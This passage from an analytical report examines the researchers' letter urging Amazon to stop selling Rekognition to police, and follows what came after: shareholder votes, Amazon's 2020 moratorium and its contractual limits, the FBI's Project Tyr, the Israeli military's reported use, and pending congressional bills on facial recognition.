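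Later studies do not settle whether skin type is the better measure. Grother and colleagues did not try to relate errors to skin tone, and warned that software for estimating skin tone might also be biased. The Federation of American Scientists noted that lighting changes how dark skin looks in a photograph, and that groups also differ in facial structure. But the study of 11 systems that Buolamwini cited found a strong effect of skin reflectance.

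### Automation bias and gender labels

Amazon's advice to police relied on a person reviewing every match. The signatories warned that automated decisions "may also seem more correct than they actually are". This tendency, known as automation bias, could cut short an officer's own analysis, they wrote. They also cited lawyers who said police did not understand the tools' parameters or how to interpret some of the results.

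Chris Adzima, the analyst who ran Rekognition in Washington County, disagreed. He said a human made the final decision, so the computer's bias did not carry over into "any results or any action taken", according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019).

Evidence since then supports the signatories. The Federation of American Scientists reports that people fail to catch many of the mistakes facial recognition makes, partly because people and the software find the same faces difficult. People are also worse at recognising faces of races other than their own. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken matches, mostly of Black people. New York police require investigators to treat a match only as a lead, yet they arrested Trevis Williams after the software suggested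 him and the victim picked him out of a photo line-up. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect the victim had first described. These cases show that human review can fail, but they are not evidence about Rekognition itself.

The letter also criticised Rekognition for offering only two gender labels. It cited Os Keyes, whose review of research on automatic gender recognition found that few studies took transgender people into account. This criticism of the product is sound, but the audit had the same limitation because it scored each answer against a male or female label. Buolamwini acknowledged in her testimony that nobody had systematic figures on how often facial recognition fails for transgender and non-binary people. The criticism is less relevant to the demand about police, who mainly used Rekognition to search for faces.

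### Selling to police without a law

Amazon had argued against any ban on the technology. The signatories replied that there were "no laws or required standards" to ensure that police used Rekognition without infringing civil liberties. According to The Verge's *AI researchers tell Amazon to stop selling 'flawed' facial recognition*, they also argued that Amazon's statement that it had received no reports of misuse meant little because no laws provided for audits of police use.

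Read literally, the claim about laws goes too far, because the Fourth Amendment and civil rights law applied to police whatever software they used. But the country had no national rule on how accurate facial recognition had to be, when police could use it or what they had to disclose. Buolamwini contrasted American police forces, which did not publish how their systems performed, with South Wales Police in Britain, which had reported a false positive rate of 91%. Without such figures, neither Amazon nor its critics could know how often searches went wrong.

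The signatories asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement because "legislation and safeguards" were not in place. This was the letter's strongest argument for a halt, because it does not depend on the disputed audit. The demand was also narrower than a ban on facial recognition technology.

The practical weakness of asking Amazon to stop selling to police was that police departments could buy from another company, perhaps one with worse software and less public scrutiny. Bengio recognised this difficulty and wanted rules that would bind every company. The passages that reporters quoted from the letter also did not specify which safeguards would be enough for sales to resume.

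Some states have since passed laws of the kind the signatories wanted. Maryland limits facial recognition to specified serious crimes and requires that defence lawyers be told when it is used, and Montana and Utah require police to get a warrant, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But companies still choose whether to submit their software to NIST, and bills in Congress for a national moratorium on government use have not become law.

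### Amazon's reply

Amazon at first declined to comment. A spokeswoman then told the New York Times that the company had updated Rekognition since the audit and had found no differences in error rates by gender and race in similar tests, according to an excerpt in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology*. In a statement that The Verge added to its story on 9 April, Amazon again called its critics' evaluations "misleading" and said its updates had improved "virtually every area of the service".

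Amazon's point about the update was fair, but its reported replies included no error rates for the new version and again referred to race rather than skin type. They also did not address the request to stop selling Rekognition to police.

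## What Amazon did afterwards, May 2019 to December 2026

Amazon kept selling Rekognition to police for 14 months after the letter reached the press. It faced pressure from its shareholders and from witnesses in Congress on the same day in May 2019.

### Shareholders and Congress, May 2019

Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about facial recognition at the annual meeting on 22 May 2019. One would have stopped the company selling the technology to governments without the board's approval. The other asked the board to commission an independent study of the threat to civil liberties. Amazon had tried to keep both off the ballot, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, said in April that the company had to allow a vote, WTVR (2019) reported.

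Both proposals failed. The table uses the vote counts in Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2019), its official report of the results, and treats abstentions as votes against, as Amazon does.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sales to governments without board approval | 8.3 million | 328.2 million | 5.5 million | 2.4% |
| Independent study of the risks | 94.2 million | 239.6 million | 8.2 million | 27.5% |

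Jeff Bezos controlled about 16% of the shares and the board opposed both proposals, according to GeekWire. If Bezos voted with the board, more than a third of the remaining votes favoured a study, but only about 3% favoured the limit on sales, which was closer to what the researchers had asked for. Neither vote was binding. At a later meeting, a similar proposal for a study won 40.69% of the vote, according to *AMAZON.COM, INC*, a page from the responsible investors' network PRI.

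Joy Buolamwini testified to the House Oversight Committee on the day of the vote. The researchers had asked only Amazon to stop selling to police, but she asked Congress to halt police adoption of the technology until it had put regulation in place. A halt would also have stopped police from switching to another supplier. In her written testimony she cited the letter as a sign of growing opposition, along with protests by technology workers and San Francisco's recent ban.

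Buolamwini also described two recent cases of mistaken identity. Facial recognition had wrongly identified Amara Majeed, a student at Brown University, as a suspect in the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, and she received death threats. Ousmane Bah, an 18-year-old, was suing Apple for a billion dollars, alleging that it had misidentified him as a thief. Buolamwini did not connect either case to Rekognition.

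In a recommendation directly relevant to what Amazon did next, she urged lawmakers not to limit their rules to facial recognition, because police could also use facial analysis to single people out. For example, software that estimates skin type could make it easier to stop people because of their colour.

Amazon also wanted a federal law along the lines Michael Punke had proposed in February 2019, but it saw no reason to stop selling Rekognition in the meantime. Andy Jassy, the head of AWS, publicly defended police use of Rekognition, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*. Amazon later told shareholders that it had rewritten its contract terms for police in early 2020 after consulting police customers and civil society groups. The new terms required agencies that used Rekognition in criminal investigations to disclose this publicly.

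### The one-year moratorium

On 10 June 2020, Amazon announced that it would suspend police use of its facial recognition for a year. Amazon wrote that Congress appeared ready to regulate the technology and that a pause "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". The two-paragraph statement did not mention accuracy, bias, the audit or the letter. Organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children could continue to use Rekognition, and Amazon named Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Marinus Analytics as examples.

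Amazon made the announcement during nationwide protests over the death of George Floyd, a Black man. He died on 25 May after a white Minneapolis police officer pressed a knee into his neck for several minutes. On 8 June, two days before Amazon's announcement, IBM said it would stop selling facial recognition. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress that day to call for police reform, according to Fortune (2020).

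Congress was considering a police reform bill, proposed by House Democrats, that would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition and banned its use with body cameras, according to press coverage collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The pause probably changed little in American policing. Pisani (2020) reported for the Associated Press, in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, that Clare Garvie, a Georgetown University researcher, had searched public records and found only two agencies that had used or tested Rekognition. They were Washington County and Orlando, and Orlando had already stopped using it. Many other departments used software from lesser-known companies, such as NEC, Idemia and Cognitec. Garvie's count may have missed some customers, since police did not always disclose what they used, but nobody had produced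 a longer list.

Buolamwini welcomed the decision, which she had not expected, and called on Microsoft and Congress to act as well. In an ACLU statement (2020), Nicole Ozer of the ACLU of Northern California also welcomed the decision, but pointed out that Amazon had taken two years to make it. Thorbecke (2020) reports in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* that other campaigners called the pause a "public relations stunt".

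On 18 May 2021, about three weeks before the one-year moratorium was due to expire, Amazon extended it until further notice. It gave no explanation, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. Congress had still not passed a law, so the reason Amazon gave in 2020 still applied. In a release from the ACLU of Washington (2021), Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU welcomed the extension and said that the threats from police use were "identical today".

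### What the moratorium covers

Amazon had announced a moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology, but the version in its contract is narrower. The AWS Service Terms of 11 May 2026, which still include the moratorium, prohibit police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature in connection with criminal investigations. Police may use the feature to identify or find missing people.

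The table applies that wording to some possible uses.

| Use of Rekognition | Does the moratorium stop it? |
|---|---|
| City police compare a suspect's face with mugshots | Yes |
| City police compare faces to find a missing child | No |
| City police search video using gender labels | No, because this is facial analysis |
| The FBI searches photographs for weapons | No, because this involves no face comparison |
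| The FBI compares faces in a criminal investigation | Unclear, because the clause does not define "police departments" |
| A foreign army compares faces | Apparently not |

The moratorium therefore does not cover gender classification, the feature that the audit had tested. It relies on the same distinction between facial recognition and facial analysis that Amazon had used to dismiss the audit. A police department could still search video for men or women.

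The contract also contains four rules for law enforcement agencies that compare faces in criminal investigations:

- A trained person must examine the evidence independently before the agency takes any action that could affect someone's civil liberties.
- Staff who make such decisions must receive training in how to run the system and interpret its results.
- The agency may not track a particular person over time without an independent review, such as a warrant, unless there is a threat of death or serious harm.
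- The agency must publish a description of how it uses facial recognition and what safeguards it has.

Two of these make Punke's proposals on human review and public reporting contractual duties. But none of the four sets a confidence threshold, although Amazon's replies to both the ACLU and the audit had relied on its advice to use 99%.

Amazon has kept its rules for police use of Rekognition even though it has suspended that use. The rules apply to any government body whose main job is criminal investigation, arrest and prosecution, which may be a wider group than the "police departments" covered by the moratorium. They could therefore be meant for federal agencies that the moratorium does not reach. Amazon also wrote the rules before the moratorium, and may have kept them in case it resumes sales.

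### Project Tyr

Whether the moratorium covered federal agencies became a practical question in January 2024, when FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the department had added an FBI project called "Amazon Rekognition – AWS – Project Tyr" to its public inventory of AI systems. The project was in its "initiation" phase, and the FBI planned to customise Rekognition to find images containing "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information".

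According to the inventory, the department had not yet decided where the training data would come from or which AI techniques the FBI would use. The department wrote that the FBI could carry out audits but could not continually test the software's code. The inventory did not mention facial recognition, and when FedScoop asked whether the FBI had access to it, neither the department nor Amazon gave a clear answer.

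Critics objected because they had understood that Amazon had stopped providing facial recognition to law enforcement in general. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, said that supplying Rekognition to the Justice Department would raise serious questions about whether Amazon had broken its promise and deceived the public. Caitlin Seeley George of the campaign group Fight for the Future made the broader complaint that a company can decide what its own promises mean.

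Amazon replied that it was false to suggest it had relaxed the moratorium. Its spokesperson, Duncan Neasham, said that Rekognition had many features that did not involve faces, and that nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI violating the moratorium.

This defence is plausible for the uses the department listed. Computer Weekly explained that customers call each Rekognition function separately, and that the function for labelling objects such as cars and guns does not return information about faces. The FBI could therefore search for weapons without comparing anyone's face. The phrase "other identifying information" is less reassuring because it could include a face.

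Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered agencies such as the FBI, whether Amazon had restricted the FBI's access to the face functions, and whether local police could use them through the FBI. Amazon answered none of these questions in the reply that Computer Weekly published. The FBI declined to comment.

The magazine also checked archived copies of Amazon's terms. A copy from 24 June 2020, two weeks after the announcement, did not mention the moratorium, and the limit to criminal investigations first appeared in a copy from 26 June. So Amazon was right that it had not recently loosened its terms, but its original announcement had given critics reason to expect more.

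Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee who brought a whistleblowing case after his dismissal, alleged that the company had broken the moratorium by selling Rekognition to British police, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Documents from the case described the use of Rekognition on millions of mugshots in a national police database. Biometric Update had not verified the documents, and Amazon denied any breach.

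### The Israeli military's use of Rekognition

In November 2026, The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers early in the Gaza war to use the company's facial recognition. The newspaper cited leaked documents and military sources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. The military reportedly used Rekognition to identify hostages taken in the attacks of 7 October 2023 and people it suspected of terrorism.

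An AWS spokesperson told The Guardian that the company has no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud and does not discuss customers without their consent. The spokesperson also denied that Israeli soldiers had worked from Amazon's Tel Aviv offices. The military told the Post that it does not comment on contracts or services related to its operational needs.

According to the leaked documents, the military unit told Amazon about the upload in early 2024 and said that it was for a facial recognition project. Amazon may well not look at its customers' photographs, but if the documents are right, it knew what these were for. Amazon's terms require the customer to obtain any legally necessary consent from the people in the pictures, but Amazon cannot easily check that the customer has done so if it does not see the work.

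None of this appears to breach the moratorium, which applies only to police departments and criminal investigations. But a wrong match in a war can be more dangerous than one in a shoplifting case, and the letter's argument about missing safeguards applies at least as strongly to military use.

### Has Congress acted?

Congress has not passed the rules that Amazon said it was waiting for. The closest thing to a national halt is the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which Democrats announced on 26 June 2020 (Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley, *Reps. Pressley, Jayapal, Tlaib, Clarke & Sens. Markey, Merkley Announce Legislation*, 2020). The bill did not advance, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 (Biometric Update, *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*) and again in March 2023.

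They introduced it again on 25 September 2026. The new version would stop federal agencies identifying people by their faces, voices or gait until Congress passed a law allowing it, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). Courts could not admit evidence that an agency gathered in breach of the ban, and people could sue over unlawful use of their data. The bill would affect local police indirectly, because states and cities would have to adopt similar moratoriums to receive certain federal grants.

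The sponsors' main concern has moved from local police to immigration enforcement. In February 2026, four of them proposed a narrower bill to ban facial recognition at the two main immigration agencies, ICE and CBP, according to *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026).

Unlike Amazon's moratorium, the September bill would clearly cover the FBI, and it would apply whichever company made the software. But every sponsor that IANS named is a Democrat, and the bill still has to pass both houses. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on facial recognition.

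### What moved Amazon?

Amazon did not say why it suspended police sales in June 2020 after defending them through two years of criticism. The timing suggests that the protests and IBM influenced the decision, which came 16 days after Floyd's death and two days after IBM's letter.

Other evidence suggests that earlier criticism also mattered. *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, published by the digital rights group Access Now, called Buolamwini and Raji's research "instrumental" in revealing bias in Rekognition and credited years of pressure from campaigners and investors. In its 2022 proxy statement, Amazon linked the moratorium to "extensive discussions" with customers, researchers, policymakers and civil society groups. Amazon was trying to reassure shareholders about the misuse of Rekognition, so it had an interest in appearing responsive. But its review of the police terms in early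 2020 shows that it was already reconsidering how it dealt with police before the protests began.

Amazon also had practical reasons to pause sales. It had few known police customers, so it was giving up little revenue, and it had wanted a federal law since at least February 2019. The pause let it press Congress for one while keeping the option of selling again. The 2021 extension fits this explanation, since Congress had not acted, but Amazon may simply have expected more criticism if it resumed sales.

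The letter's own influence is especially hard to isolate. Amazon adopted something close to the letter's central demand, a halt to police sales until legislation was in place, and the Associated Press mentioned the letter when it reported the news. But the ACLU, Amazon's employees and some of its investors had asked for a halt before the researchers did.

### What the dispute did for external audits

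Wood and Punke questioned the researchers' conduct as well as their results, and a company of Amazon's size could seriously damage two students' reputations. Some critics have read Amazon's response to the audit as a campaign to discredit two Black women. However, Amazon had been similarly dismissive of the ACLU's test, so its posts alone do not show that the researchers' race or gender affected how it treated them.

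The auditors also became more critical of their own method. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru, Mitchell and colleagues, 2020) examined how a well-meant audit of facial recognition can do harm. Buolamwini was a co-author, and both Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had signed the letter. One concern was that a company may fix only what an audit tests. If the audit covers only gender labels, the company can improve those and announce that it has dealt with bias, while its age estimates or face matching remain as unequal as before.

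Wider audits have their own drawback, because they need more photographs of people. Buolamwini had told Congress that companies, governments and academics often collected images of people's faces without consent. Darker-skinned people made up between 5.4% and 35.6% of the faces in seven prominent datasets she listed. Correcting that imbalance means collecting more photographs of the people whom facial recognition already puts at greatest risk.

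Amazon's current terms allow outsiders to test its services, but anyone who publishes the results must also disclose everything needed to repeat the test, both publicly and to Amazon. This rule would have settled Punke's complaint about missing data and settings. It might also have obliged Raji and Buolamwini to give Amazon the PPB photographs, which IBM and Microsoft had been unable to get because of the licence. A company with the test images can check an audit properly, but it can also tune its product to them.
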